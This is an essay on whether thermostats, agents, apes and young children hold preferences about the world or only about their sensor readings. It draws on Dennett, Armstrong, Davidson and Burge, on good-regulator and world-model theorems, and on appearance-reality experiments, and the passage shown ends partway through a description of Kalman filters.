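This reply doesn't work for the ordinary thermostat, because it has only one signal. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* contrasts the thermostat with an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input. No single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases, so saying that the animal wants food unifies them. A thermostat closes its switch for the same mechanical reason every time, so saying that it wants the room at 65 °F doesn't unify anything further. By this standard, the ordinary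 thermostat has no goal about either the room or its reading.

### Preferences as an interpretation

Stuart Armstrong, who studies how an AI could learn human values, goes further than Dennett. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation that someone chooses for a purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett's observer wants to predict behaviour, while Armstrong's wants to know which preferences to satisfy. Armstrong holds that predicting an agent's behaviour correctly does not guarantee satisfying the right preferences, because very different preferences can lead to the same predictions.

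A thermostat with the rule "heat when the reading is below 20" shows how this can happen. We could describe it in any of these ways:

- It chooses the best action, wants the room at 20 °C and takes its sensor to be correct.
- It chooses the best action and wants its reading to be 20.
- It always chooses the worst action and wants the room to be as far as possible from 20 °C.

The last description is perverse, but it gives the right prediction whenever the sensor works. Armstrong claims that neither prediction nor simplicity will always single out the description that people find natural. He says that even an AI that predicted human behaviour perfectly could conclude that people are fully rational, and that this conclusion would not be wrong.

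In *An algorithm with preferences*, Armstrong treats what an entity wants as an interpretation of what it does and what algorithm it follows. The interpretation is easier if the algorithm has a separate variable for the goal. Most thermostats have one, since the owner can turn the dial from 20 to 17 without changing the rest of the mechanism. This makes it an objective fact that the number 20 plays a special part in the device. But that fact doesn't determine whether the goal is for the room or the sensor to be at 20 degrees, since the dial has the same position in either case.

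A commenter called Veedrac objected that Armstrong had shown only that there are many ways to write a preference down. He compared this to temperature, which we can put on a scale that rises with heat or on one that falls, even though some things are objectively hotter than others. In the same way, he said, he objectively likes some things more than others, whatever function someone uses to describe this. Armstrong replied that an outside observer need not find any specific preferences in people, but that people can define their own well enough through empathy and reflection.

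Neither Veedrac's nor Armstrong's account of human preferences applies well to a thermostat. A thermostat doesn't feel the kind of liking that Veedrac relied on, and it can't reflect on its goals as Armstrong expects people to do. Whether or not human preferences are only a matter of interpretation, it is hard to find anything in a thermostat beyond its mechanism, its history and the uses people have for it.

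### A thermostat with three sensors

Suppose a thermostat has three sensors in different parts of the room and compares the median (middle) reading with the set point. If the sensors read 20, 20 and 35, the median is 20, and the faulty sensor has no effect on the heating. If two are faulty and the readings are 20, 35 and 35, the median is 35, so the heating goes off even though the room is at the right temperature, and it stays off if the faulty sensors are stuck at 35.

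The table gives the temperature at which the room settles when the set point is 20 °C and each faulty sensor is off by a constant amount. For comparison, it also includes a thermostat that uses the average of the same three sensors.

| Fault | Room, using the median | Room, using the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| One sensor 3 °C too high | 20 °C | 19 °C |
| One sensor 15 °C too high | 20 °C | 15 °C |
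| One 3 °C too high, one 3 °C too low | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Two sensors 3 °C too high | 17 °C | 18 °C |

The median protects the room completely against one bad sensor, however bad it is, and against two that err in opposite directions. If two err in the same direction by the same amount, the whole error reaches the room, and the average does slightly better. Suppose each sensor has a 0.1 chance of being faulty, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are faulty is

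3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The median is therefore wrong less than a third as often as a single sensor. If all three sensors hang above the same radiator, their errors are no longer independent, and most of this advantage disappears.

The device arguably has an implicit model of error, even though nothing in it stands for "sensor wrong". The median is the number with the smallest total distance from the three readings. For 20, 20 and 35, the total distance is 15 from the median (20) and 20 from the average (25). The median is the most likely temperature if errors are independent and the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size. If errors instead follow a bell curve, in which large ones are much rarer, the average is the most likely temperature. Choosing the median over the average therefore amounts to assuming something about how sensors fail, and that assumption is false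 when two sensors are above the same radiator, because their errors are not independent.

Even if the designer made this assumption, it doesn't follow that the thermostat itself uses a model of error. Unlike the single-sensor thermostat, it does have a value for the room's temperature that is separate from any one sensor's reading. When the third sensor reads 35 and the median is 20, subtracting the median from the reading would give the size of the sensor's error. But no part of the device does this subtraction or would use the result.

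A slightly more elaborate thermostat could record each sensor's distance from the median and disregard any sensor that is more than five degrees away for a whole day. If the third sensor fails in January and the second in February, the readings will be 20, 35 and 35. The simple device takes the median, 35, and turns the heating off. The elaborate one has already disregarded the third sensor, so it is left with 20 and 35. These two readings alone don't show which sensor is right, but the device can sound an alarm because they disagree, or favour the sensor that has not suddenly jumped. Its record of past errors changes how it responds to the same three readings. The simple median rule has no such record, so it is better described as embodying an assumption about error than as modelling error.

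The median thermostat therefore works despite some misreports, without representing any of them. It also shows that a thermostat need not prefer the reading of any particular sensor. If someone moves a warm lamp from one sensor to the next, each sensor's reading rises in turn while the room stays at 20 °C. By the sabotage test, the room's temperature is then a better candidate for the controlled variable than any individual sensor's reading, although the median at the comparator is better still.

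The device does not have a world preference in the formal sense. Its heating depends only on the three readings and whether the heater is already on, so it responds the same way to a room at 20 °C with accurate sensors and a room at 17 °C with all three sensors reading three degrees too high. A defender of the error-model thesis can say that the device has a preference about a combination of readings, while an opponent who starts from function can say that the combination is there to track the room. The third sensor makes the device less vulnerable to sensor errors but doesn't settle this disagreement.

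### The good regulator theorem

A system that succeeds reliably in many circumstances might have to contain a model, whatever its designer intended. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed this in the title of their 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A *regulator* is anything that keeps some quantity within bounds, so the claim, if true, covers every working thermostat.

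Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than their paper's title. Richens, Abel and colleagues explain in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment must be deterministic. Entropy here measures how unpredictable the environment's state is, and a deterministic regulator always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpreted the list of these responses as a model. But the list may contain the same action for every state, so a heater that is always on could count as a model of the house. Entropy also doesn't depend on which temperature the room stays at, so a room that is always at 5 °C has the same entropy, zero, as one that is always at 20 °C.

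Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the original theorem doesn't cover every good regulator, only those that are not "unnecessarily complex". They replace it with a theorem that does, but in which the model is something an observer attributes to the system. The observer chooses a *good set* of states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The system is a good regulator if the good set contains a collection of states that the system and its environment never leave once they are in it.

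A thermostat that works in whole degrees shows what the theorem provides. Let the room warm by one degree per step when the heater is on and cool by one degree when it is off. The heater turns off when the reading reaches 21 and on when it falls to 19. Starting with the heater on at 19 °C, the thermostat and the room go through four combinations and then repeat them:

1. heater on, room at 19 °C
2. heater on, room at 20 °C
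3. heater off, room at 21 °C
4. heater off, room at 20 °C

An observer can now say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 °C when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 °C when it is off. These beliefs change consistently with the readings. If the heater is on and the next reading is 21, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room was at 21 °C, which is one of the two temperatures the observer says the thermostat considers possible once the heater goes off. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator this way.

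To include sensor error, suppose that a lamp raises the thermostat's reading by three degrees in some states. If the good set consists of rooms between 19 and 21 °C, the thermostat can stay inside it only if the lamp is off, so the observer must say that it always believes its sensor is sound. If the good set consists of *readings* between 19 and 21, the thermostat succeeds with or without the lamp. When the heater is on, the observer can then say that the thermostat believes the room is either at 19 or 20 °C with the lamp off, or at 16 or 17 °C with the lamp on. Only the interpretation on which the thermostat cares about its reading leaves open whether the sensor is wrong.

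Both interpretations fit the same device, and Virgo and colleagues say that the observer can choose between them. Their theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and whose attributed beliefs never change. They call such a model trivial, and contrast it with the one they would attribute to a detective who learns from clues and witnesses. The thermostat's model of temperature is a little better than the doorstop's, because the attributed belief changes when the heater switches on or off. But the attributed belief that the sensor is sound never changes, so in that respect the thermostat's model is no better than the doorstop's.

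### What general competence requires

Richens and colleagues require more of an agent than regulation and reach a stronger conclusion. They consider an agent that can be given many different goals, including long sequences of them, and achieves each nearly as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that someone could work out approximately how the environment responds to each action by giving the agent goals and watching its first action for each one. In this sense the agent's behaviour contains a model of its world.

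The proof works like a series of bets. Suppose a heater starts with probability 0.7 each time the agent tries it. An experimenter asks the agent to take one action if it will aim for at most *k* starts in ten attempts, and another if it will aim for more than *k*. When *k* is 6, the chance of at most six starts is about 0.35, so a good agent aims for more than six. When *k* is 7, the chance of at most seven starts is about 0.62, so it aims for at most seven. This switch shows that the agent's behaviour takes account of the heater starting about seven times in ten.

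If *p* is the true probability of some change in the environment, the experimenter's estimate will be wrong by at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

Here *n* is the number of successive goals the agent can handle, and *δ* is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. For *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 101, a perfect agent reveals the probability to within about 0.065, and an agent with half the best possible chance of success reveals it to within about 0.092. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues also recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

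An ordinary thermostat falls far short of this standard. Its owner can change the set point but can't ask it to heat the bedroom twice and then cool the kitchen. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its action can be optimal without revealing anything about how its environment works. They add that their main theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

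The theorem also assumes that the agent fully observes its environment. No two states give the same reading, so the agent has no sensor error to model, and the result can't show that a general agent must model such error. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what an agent would have to learn about latent variables if it observed only part of its environment.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption. The agent receives observations that depend probabilistically on the state, but its goals still concern the states themselves. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The experimenter can recover how actions change states, but the proof gives no method for recovering how states produce observations, which is where sensor error would appear.

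This is possible because the agent in the proof hardly uses its sensors. After its first choice it moves at random, and with no time limit it eventually reaches the states that matter. In a simpler example from the same paper, two states look alike, and the agent must take a different action in each to reach a third. An agent that always responds to the same observation with the same action will never reach the third state, but one that chooses at random will. Cifuentes notes that an agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has, and that the result might not hold if speed also mattered.

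An agent can need an accurate model of how the world changes without needing a model of how its sensors fail. This is consistent with *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), which says that people use "world model" for many kinds of model and that such a model need not capture every aspect of an environment.

The result gives less support to the claim that the agent's preferences concern the world. Cifuentes defines the goals over hidden states and counts the agent as successful when those states occur. If the goals were about observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. The theorem shows what follows from success at goals about the world, but it assumes that the agent has such goals, and whether a thermostat has them is the point in dispute.

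Some tasks do depend on the sensor's reliability. In the earlier example of a sensor with a 0.2 chance of bias, a perfect second thermometer was worth 0.2 to an agent that wanted the room at 20 °C. If an experimenter varies the price of using that thermometer, an agent that pays when the price is below 0.2 and refuses when it is above reveals the chance of bias, just as the other agent revealed how often the heater starts. To choose well across sensors with many different chances of bias, the agent would have to take account of how often each one misreports. This would require something like a model of error, but only because the agent's tasks, unlike a thermostat's, include deciding whether to trust a sensor.

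## Whether thought about the world requires a grasp of error

An agent that decides when to pay for a second thermometer has to allow for a faulty sensor, but it doesn't need the idea that its own beliefs can be false. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that having beliefs requires this idea, and that wanting anything requires beliefs. If he was right, a model of sensor error is not enough for preferences about the world. Tyler Burge replied that Davidson's requirement was too strong, because many animals perceive distant objects without any grasp of error. Young children and apes seem to want things in the world but have a limited understanding of misleading appearances, so experiments with them bear on both views.

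### Davidson's argument

Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, asks what makes an animal, or anything else, rational. His answer is that it has *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as beliefs, hopes and intentions whose content we can give in a "that" clause. Confused, absurd or mistaken attitudes still count. He declines to say whether dolphins, apes or politicians qualify, but his argument has a clear consequence for the dolphins and apes:

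1. A creature has propositional attitudes only if it has beliefs.
2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has a language.
4. Therefore only a creature with a language has propositional attitudes.

Premise 1 depends on the idea that having one kind of attitude requires having others. For example, someone who hopes that the room is warm must have some beliefs about rooms and warmth, because otherwise nothing would make it a hope about the room.

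Davidson supports premise 2 with an argument about surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you turn the pocket out and find nothing. Your surprise involves a contrast between what you believed before and what you believe now, whereas a loud noise can startle a creature that expected nothing in particular. To notice the contrast, you have to believe that your earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson concludes that anything capable of surprise has the concept of a false belief. He also holds that anything with beliefs is capable of surprise, and premise 2 follows from these two claims.

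Davidson's coin example supports only the claim about what surprise involves. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.95 to a coin being in a box, opens the box and sees no coin. It lowers the probability to nearly 0, and the large gap between the two numbers causes it to revise its estimates for similar boxes. The robot has responded to its error without representing its earlier estimate as an error. Davidson could say that the robot has only changed its state and was never surprised. That may be a fair use of the word, but he would then need a separate reason for thinking that every believer can be surprised in this richer sense.

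How much premise 2 demands depends on what it takes to have the concept of belief. *Davidson's Master Argument* points out that in both "Thought and Talk" and "Rational Animals", Davidson also uses another criterion, that a believer must have the concept of *objective truth*, truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. On this more modest reading, a believer only has to appreciate that things may not be as it takes them to be, and needs no theory of beliefs as mental states.

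Even so, a person can have a true or false belief without understanding that beliefs can be true or false. Davidson observes in *Externalisms* that sceptics about knowledge take beliefs to be objectively true or false, because otherwise they would have nothing to doubt. A critic can agree that every belief is objectively true or false but deny that every believer must know this.

Premise 3 depends on what Davidson called *triangulation*. Suppose two people enter a cold room, shiver, and react to each other's shivering as well as to the cold. Each person's sensations have many causes, including the state of their own skin, but the cold room is a cause they share. When one of them says "cold" and the other disagrees, both have a use for the idea that one of them is wrong. Davidson therefore uses triangulation to explain both which of a thought's many causes the thought is about and where the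 contrast between true and false comes from.

A thermostat with three sensors also responds to a cause that its inputs share, but the sensors do not respond to one another, and nothing in the device treats their disagreement as a mistake. Davidson thought that only communication could supply the idea of a mistake. He admitted in "Rational Animals" that he did not know how to prove this, although he could not see where else a creature might get the concept of objective truth. Premise 3 is therefore less secure than it looks in the numbered argument. Someone could accept that believers need a grasp of error and still think that a solitary creature might learn about error by reaching for things that turn out not to be there.

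### A wrong sensor and a wrong belief

Davidson's argument resembles the error-model thesis in that, on both, a state is about the world only if whoever has it can distinguish how things seem from how they are. But the error-model thesis requires only a model in which a sensor can be wrong, while Davidson requires a language and a concept of error that thinkers can apply to their own beliefs.

An agent can represent errors in its sensor without representing errors in its own estimates. The agent that could put a candle under its sensor has a model that includes the sensor's bias, so it can represent a cold room in which the reading is 20. If it gives a probability of 0.9 to the room being warm and the room is cold, its estimate is misleading, but nothing in its model represents that estimate. A person can also have a faulty sensor without a false belief, as when a boiler attendant knows that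 the gauge has stuck at 320 and has a true belief about the pressure.

By Davidson's standard, the agent with the candle has no beliefs and therefore doesn't want a warm room. The error-model thesis would still be true, but meeting its condition would not be enough for a system to want anything about the world. This conclusion concerns wanting as a propositional attitude. The agent still ranks a warm room above a cold one with the same reading, and the argument gives no reason to deny that this ranking depends on the modelled room. Someone who uses "preference" for such rankings can accept everything Davidson says about belief.

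### Burge and size constancy

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge argues against a family of views on which an individual can represent the world only if it can also represent some of the general conditions that make such representation possible. He includes the view of Davidson, who directed his doctoral dissertation (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Tyler Burge*).

Burge replies that representing the world begins with perception, which human adults share with infants and many animals. According to the *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), he thinks perception is so widespread because perceivers need not represent the conditions that make it possible. Schwarz adds in *Review of Tyler Burge* that, on this account, an organism can attribute properties to objects around it as long as it has a suitable causal relation to its surroundings, even if it has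 no language and doesn't know what it takes to be an object of that kind.

Burge's evidence comes from the *perceptual constancies*, which are abilities to perceive a property as staying the same while the stimulation it produces changes. A ball rolling away from you seems to stay the same size, although its image on your retina shrinks. If the ball has diameter *s* and is at distance *d*, it takes up a visual angle of

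θ = 2 arctan(*s* / 2*d*)

A 10 cm ball 1 metre away takes up 5.72° of the field of view, and so does a 20 cm ball 2 metres away. The angle alone doesn't determine whether the ball is small and near or large and far away.

A visual system can estimate the distance from other information, such as the angle between the lines of sight of two eyes, which turn inwards to look at something close. If the eyes are 6 cm apart, this angle is 3.44° for a ball at 1 metre and 1.72° for one at 2 metres. For small angles, the ball's size is approximately the distance between the eyes multiplied by the ball's visual angle and divided by the angle between the lines of sight.

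| Ball | Visual angle | Angle between lines of sight | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm, at 1 m | 5.72° | 3.44° | 10 cm |
| 10 cm, at 2 m | 2.86° | 1.72° | 10 cm |
| 20 cm, at 2 m | 5.72° | 1.72° | 20 cm |

Real visual systems use many more cues, but this simple version is enough to produce the effect. The estimate follows the ball's size rather than either angle. It can also be wrong. If prisms in front of the eyes reduce the angle between the lines of sight to 1.72° while a 10 cm ball is 1 metre away, the system estimates the ball's width as 20 cm. An animal that reaches for the ball will then open its hand or mouth too wide. On Burge's view, the animal has misperceived the ball, even if it has no concept of prisms, eyes or being mistaken.

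### Replies to Burge

Davidson could accept all of this about perception. His argument concerns beliefs and other propositional attitudes, and an animal might perceive a ball as 10 cm wide without believing anything about it. Both philosophers would then be partly right. It would still be unclear whether the animal's wants are more like its perceptions or more like beliefs, because perceiving the size of a ball is different from preferring one ball to another.

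Other philosophers deny that perception can be right or wrong. On their view, seeing puts someone in contact with objects, and mistakes arise only when that person judges what the objects are. In the prism case, the error would be the judgement that the ball is 20 cm wide. This makes error a matter of judgement and belief again, where Davidson's argument applies. The view also makes it harder to explain what goes wrong when animals that make no judgements reach clumsily.

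A different difficulty is that simple machines can have constancies too. Suppose a thermostat hangs above a radiator that warms its sensor by three degrees whenever the heating is on, and it is designed to subtract three degrees from the reading at those times. In a room at 20 °C, the sensor reads 23 with the heating on and 20 with it off, and the thermostat registers 20 in both cases. Like the visual system, it reaches the same value for the same condition from different inputs. If someone closes the radiator's valve, the thermostat will still subtract three degrees whenever the heating is on. It will then wrongly register the 20 °C room as 17 °C, without representing the closed valve.

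Schwarz reports that Burge distinguishes representation from merely carrying information, so Burge would presumably deny that this thermostat perceives anything. His account is about the sensory states of organisms, and a thermostat arguably has none. But then something other than the constancy must separate the animal from the thermostat. Critics have also been puzzled by Burge's confidence that constancies are enough for perception, since this seems to be partly an empirical question.

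Constancies don't meet the formal condition for a world preference either. The estimated size depends only on the two angles, so two situations with the same angles get the same estimate. A 20 cm ball at 2 metres and a 10 cm ball seen through prisms at 1 metre give the same angles, so an animal that uses only the estimate can't prefer one to the other. A sceptic can therefore say that the animal's state is really about a combination of inputs, as loqi said of the thermostat's.

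Burge has a better answer to this sceptic than a thermostat's defender. Psychologists who study vision explain an animal's reaching or jumping by the sizes and distances it perceives, because these connect behaviour across very different patterns of stimulation. A description in terms of angles would be accurate but would have to mention every cue the animal could use. Dennett defends describing the enriched thermostat as wanting a warm room in a similar way, and the argument becomes stronger as the number of cues grows. It supports the claim that an animal's perception is about the ball even if the animal has no grasp of error, but it does not show that the animal could care whether the ball was really there if everything it would ever perceive were the same either way.

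### The sponge that looks like a rock

Psychologists have studied when children start to distinguish how an object looks from what it is. In *Development of the appearance–reality distinction*, Flavell, Flavell and Green (1983) showed preschoolers a sponge that looked like a rock, let them feel it, and asked what it looked like and what it "really and truly" was. *Three-Year-Olds Understand Appearance and Reality* (Moll and Tomasello, 2011) reports that most children between four and five said it looked like a rock but was a sponge, while the vast majority of three-year-olds said it was a sponge and looked like one.

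Flavell, Green and Flavell (1986), in *Development of Knowledge About the Appearance-Reality Distinction*, ran seven studies in which many three-year-olds failed the simplest tasks and did not respond to efforts to teach them the difference between appearance and reality. Bigozzi, DiCosimo and Vettori (2016) tested 91 preschoolers and also found that the 37 three-year-olds gave many wrong answers and the older children far fewer.

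Three-year-olds sometimes report how a thing really is when asked how it looks, and sometimes do the reverse. When an experimenter puts a glass of milk behind a red filter and asks what it looks like, they insist that it looks like milk and not fruit punch. When asked about its colour, they mostly judge that the liquid really is red. In both cases they give one answer where an adult would give two. One explanation is that children this age cannot keep two descriptions of the same object in mind.

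Deák (2006), in *Do children really confuse appearance and reality?*, rejected this explanation and argued that the children misunderstand the unusual sequence of questions. In the standard test, an adult asks two questions in a row about one object and offers the same two words as answers each time. Deák and his colleagues used the same format for questions that had nothing to do with appearances. They showed children a square of fur with a bell attached and asked, "What is this made of, fur or a bell?" and "What does it have, fur or a bell?" Some children gave the same answer to both questions, and these children also tended to fail the standard test. Scores on such control tests accounted for up to 40 per cent of the variation in scores on the standard test, after allowing for age and verbal ability.

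Deák also describes an ordinary conversation in which a girl of 41 months, looking at a Dalmatian puppet, called it a dog and then a puppet. She agreed that it was a dog and a puppet but denied that it was a dog and a cat. This is hard to explain if she could describe an object in only one way.

If the wording of the questions causes the errors, children should do better when they can answer with an action. In 1971, King used an optical illusion to change the apparent lengths of two sticks, as Karg, Schmelz and colleagues report in a later paper on apes. Among children aged four to six, 58 per cent succeeded on a nonverbal test, while 30 per cent answered both spoken questions correctly.

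Sapp, Lee and Muir reported success among three-and-a-half-year-olds in 2000. In their studies, children had to choose an object to put in front of the camera when someone wanted a picture of a rock, and an object to use when someone wanted to wipe a table. They chose a sponge that looked like a rock for both purposes. But as Moll and Tomasello point out, in three of the four experiments the other objects offered for the photograph, such as a cup and an apple, looked nothing like a rock. A child only had to notice which object resembled one. The last experiment offered a choice between a real rock and the sponge, but the adult asked for something to wipe off dirt, so the child only had to know that the soft object wipes well.

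### One object or two

Moll and Tomasello ran two studies designed to avoid these problems, each with 24 children who were just over three on average. In one, each child saw what a chocolate bar and an eraser that looked like one were for, and tried them out. An adult then put the two side by side and asked for "the real, true chocolate" or for what "only looks like chocolate". The child had to point at or touch one of the objects.

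In the other study, the adult held up only the eraser that looked like chocolate and asked what it looked like or what it really was. Children answered by pointing to a real chocolate bar or an ordinary eraser. A child who guessed would be right half the time in either study.

| Task | Asked about appearance | Asked about reality |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between a real and a deceptive object | 62% correct | 69% correct |
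| Match one deceptive object to its appearance or its kind | 64% correct | 34% correct |

With two objects, the children did better than chance on both requests, though Moll and Tomasello admit that the children's performance was far from excellent. With one object, the adult's question made almost no difference. The children pointed to the chocolate in 64 per cent of trials when she asked what the object looked like and in 66 per cent when she asked what it really was.

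Moll and Tomasello explain the contrast by distinguishing between *taking* a perspective and *confronting* two perspectives. A three-year-old can work out which object someone would call real chocolate, but cannot yet judge explicitly that the same object looks like chocolate and is an eraser.

Deák's explanation does not easily account for these results. In the study where children succeeded, the adult made two requests in a row about each pair of objects, so a child who repeated the first choice would have got one right and one wrong. But the children in the other study may have found the question hard for a different reason. The child had to ignore a perfect visual match and point to an ordinary eraser to show what a brown, chocolate-shaped thing "really" was. Moll and Tomasello accept that appearance probably dominated because the adult did not name the alternatives. They also can't explain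 why three-year-olds in an earlier study by Rice and colleagues did better on the standard questions when a real rock and a real sponge lay on the table.

The distinction between taking and confronting perspectives matters for the error-model thesis, which requires a system to represent cases where its sensors show X but the situation is Y. This involves two descriptions of a single case, so it resembles the task that the three-year-olds failed. If they could not represent such a case in any form, the thesis would imply that three-year-olds have no preferences that go beyond their readings, at least about things they can perceive.

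The experiments do not support such a strong conclusion. The children had rubbed out pencil lines with the deceptive eraser before they failed to say what it really was. An adult had shown them how, so this does not prove that they understood what it was, but they could act on what the object did despite how it looked. A system may represent an object's appearance and its kind separately, and use both to guide its actions, but be unable to use them to answer a question. A child who fails a verbal test, or one that replaces words with pointing, may therefore still have some model of misleading appearances.

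### Apes with lenses, sticks and mirrors

Apes cannot take a verbal test, so researchers infer what they understand from the food they choose. Krachun, Call and Tomasello (2009), in *Can chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) discriminate appearance from reality?*, offered chimpanzees a small grape behind a magnifying lens and a big grape behind a minimising lens, so that the big grape looked smaller. As a group the chimpanzees failed, but several individuals reliably chose the big grape. Children passed a version of the same test at four and a half, but not at four.

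A chimpanzee might succeed by learning to pick whatever looks smaller. To check this, Krachun and colleagues gave the chimpanzees a test without lenses in which they had to point to the smaller grape to receive the bigger one, and all of them failed. In another control, the experimenters blocked the animals' view for a while before the choice. Several still chose correctly, so they had not simply kept their eyes on the big grape.

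Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2014), in *All Great Ape Species (Gorilla gorilla, Pan paniscus, Pan troglodytes, Pongo abelii)*, thought the lenses might have made the task needlessly strange, because wild apes see things partly hidden by leaves but never through lenses. They used two pretzel sticks, 13 cm and 6.5 cm long, and a board that covered most of the long stick and less of the short one, so that the long stick looked shorter. They tested 13 chimpanzees, seven bonobos, five orangutans, four gorillas and 24 children aged about two and a half.

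Everyone chose while the board was in place, but what they had seen beforehand varied. On some trials they first saw the uncovered sticks. On others they saw the misleading view, then the uncovered sticks, then the misleading view again. On control trials they saw only the misleading view.

| What the subject saw before choosing | Apes chose the longer stick | Children chose the longer stick |
|---|---|---|
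| True lengths, then misleading view | 85.9% | 65.6% |
| Misleading view, true lengths, misleading view | 84.5% | 68.8% |
| Misleading view only | 20.5% | 23.6% |

The apes outperformed the children, perhaps because the apes got to eat the pretzels while the children fed wooden sticks to a puppet. Each group did equally well whether or not its first impression had been wrong. Some subjects pointed to the wrong stick at first, switched when the board was removed, and kept their new choice when the board was put back.

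The control trials show a limit to this success. Some apes had already completed 48 trials in which the shorter-looking stick was the longer one, yet they did no better than apes without this experience. The children with the most experience did worse than those with none. These results make it unlikely that either group had learned a rule about choosing the shorter-looking stick, and suggest that neither had formed a general suspicion of the board. Karg and colleagues conclude that the subjects relied on what they had recently seen and had at most a limited, implicit understanding of the difference between appearance and reality.

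A simpler mechanism might explain even that, since an ape could remember that the better stick was on the left and ignore the present view without representing it as misleading. Karg and colleagues could not completely rule out that the animals followed the long stick with their eyes. They also agree that *conservation*, the understanding that a thing stays the same size when its appearance changes, might be enough to solve the task. An ape that remembers the true length has a stored value that differs from what it now sees. This is more than a thermostat with one sensor has, but it is not a model in which views can be wrong.

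Krachun later tested chimpanzees with other illusions in *Smoke and mirrors* (2016). Besides the lenses, the experiments used a mirror to change the apparent number of food items and tinted filters to change their apparent colour. Some chimpanzees passed each test. *Intuitive optics* (Völter and Call, 2018) reports that in the mirror test, the experimenter put a mirror into the box with less food while a chimpanzee watched, doubling the apparent amount. Three of the six chimpanzees chose the other box.

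One of the three also passed a harder version, in which the experimenter shuffled the boxes out of sight. She could no longer rely on remembering where the larger amount was, so she had to look again and choose the box that appeared to hold less. Völter and Call take this to mean that she used the misleading appearance to find the food instead of ignoring it. This is the closest any of these tests comes to showing a model of misreports in an ape, because she had to connect what she saw with a different amount of food. But she was one of six chimpanzees, and she may have remembered only what the better box looked like after the mirror went into the other one.

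Völter and Call also report new experiments in which 24 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans had to find a piece of banana hidden under one of two covers. The apes did better when they could see its reflection in a mirror or its shadow on a screen than when they had no cue, and they reached for the covered food, not the image. Völter and Call note that a simple association between an image and a nearby reward could produce some success of this kind. They also describe earlier work in which chimpanzees used live video to guide their hands to a mark they couldn't see directly, and distinguished the live picture from a recording. A recording is a reading that no longer matches the situation, so telling it from live video is relevant to the error-model thesis, though the chimpanzees may have relied only on whether the picture moved with their hands.

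### What the experiments can and cannot test

These results don't refute Davidson. An ape that chooses the stick that looks shorter has distinguished how long the stick looks from how long it is, but it may have no concept of a false *belief*. In *A New Change-of-Contents False Belief Test*, Krachun, Carpenter and colleagues noted that chimpanzees had consistently failed the few tests of whether they understood that another individual was mistaken. A later eye-tracking study suggested that apes could anticipate where someone with a false belief would look for an object. Krachun and Robert Lurz were not convinced. In *Chimps May Be Capable of Comprehending the Minds of Others*, they told Scientific American that the apes could have used a simple rule that agents search for things where they last saw them.

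In children, understanding that appearances can mislead also does not always go with understanding that beliefs can be false. Deák found that scores on tests of the two usually correlated below 0.30, and that the highest correlations came from studies that worded both tests almost identically. The two tests seem to measure mostly different abilities. This is awkward for Davidson if he wants a single grasp of error to explain both, though he could say that a child has real beliefs only once she has all of these abilities.

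Even a perfect score would be little evidence of whether an ape has preferences about the world or only about its own sensations. An ape that chooses the longer pretzel soon eats it and gets more taste and a fuller stomach, so it would make the same choice if it cared only about its future sensations. The pretzel's apparent length is misleading when the ape chooses, but everything the ape experiences afterwards matches the true length. To separate the two preferences, an experimenter would have to offer outcomes that the ape expected to be different but to feel the same forever, and there is no obvious way to make an ape expect that.

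The children in the same study come slightly closer to such a case, because they wanted the sticks for a duck puppet and not for themselves. The duck ate only big sticks and jumped for joy when it got one. But the experimenter held each stick in her hand inside the puppet and removed it when the child wasn't looking. A child would have chosen the same stick whether they wanted the duck to be fed or wanted to see it jump, but only the wish to see it jump was fulfilled.

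## Whether modelling sensor error is enough

The error-model thesis does not claim that a model of sensor error is sufficient for a preference about the world. Whether it is sufficient is a question better studied in machines than in apes, because an engineer can build such a model into a machine, inspect it, and see what the machine does with it, whereas psychologists have to infer from an ape's choices whether it has one at all.

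### Controllers that estimate their own sensors' faults

Engineers who design controllers for aircraft or chemical plants can't count on someone noticing that a sensor has failed, so they often make the controller check its own sensors. The controller first calculates the *residual*, which is the measured reading minus the reading a model predicts. Suppose a room is at 20 °C, the heating is off and it is 5 °C outdoors. If the room cools at a rate of one-tenth of the temperature difference per hour, as in the earlier example, it should be at about 18.6 °C an hour later. A reading of 18.7 °C gives a residual of 0.1 °C, which is probably noise, but a reading of 21.6 °C gives a residual of 3 °C.

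A large residual shows only that the model and the reading disagree. The sensor may have a fault, or someone may have lit a fire. To weigh such possibilities, engineers often use a *Kalman filter*, a procedure that keeps an estimate of each hidden quantity along with a measure of its uncertainty. Here the hidden quantities are the room's temperature, *T*, and the sensor's bias, *B*, and the reading is *T* + *B* plus noise. The filter repeats four steps:

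1. It predicts the new *T* from the state of the heater and the outdoor temperature, and predicts that *B* has not changed.
2. It adds the two to get a predicted reading.
3. It subtracts this from the actual reading to get the residual.
4. It divides the residual between the two estimates, giving more to the less certain one.

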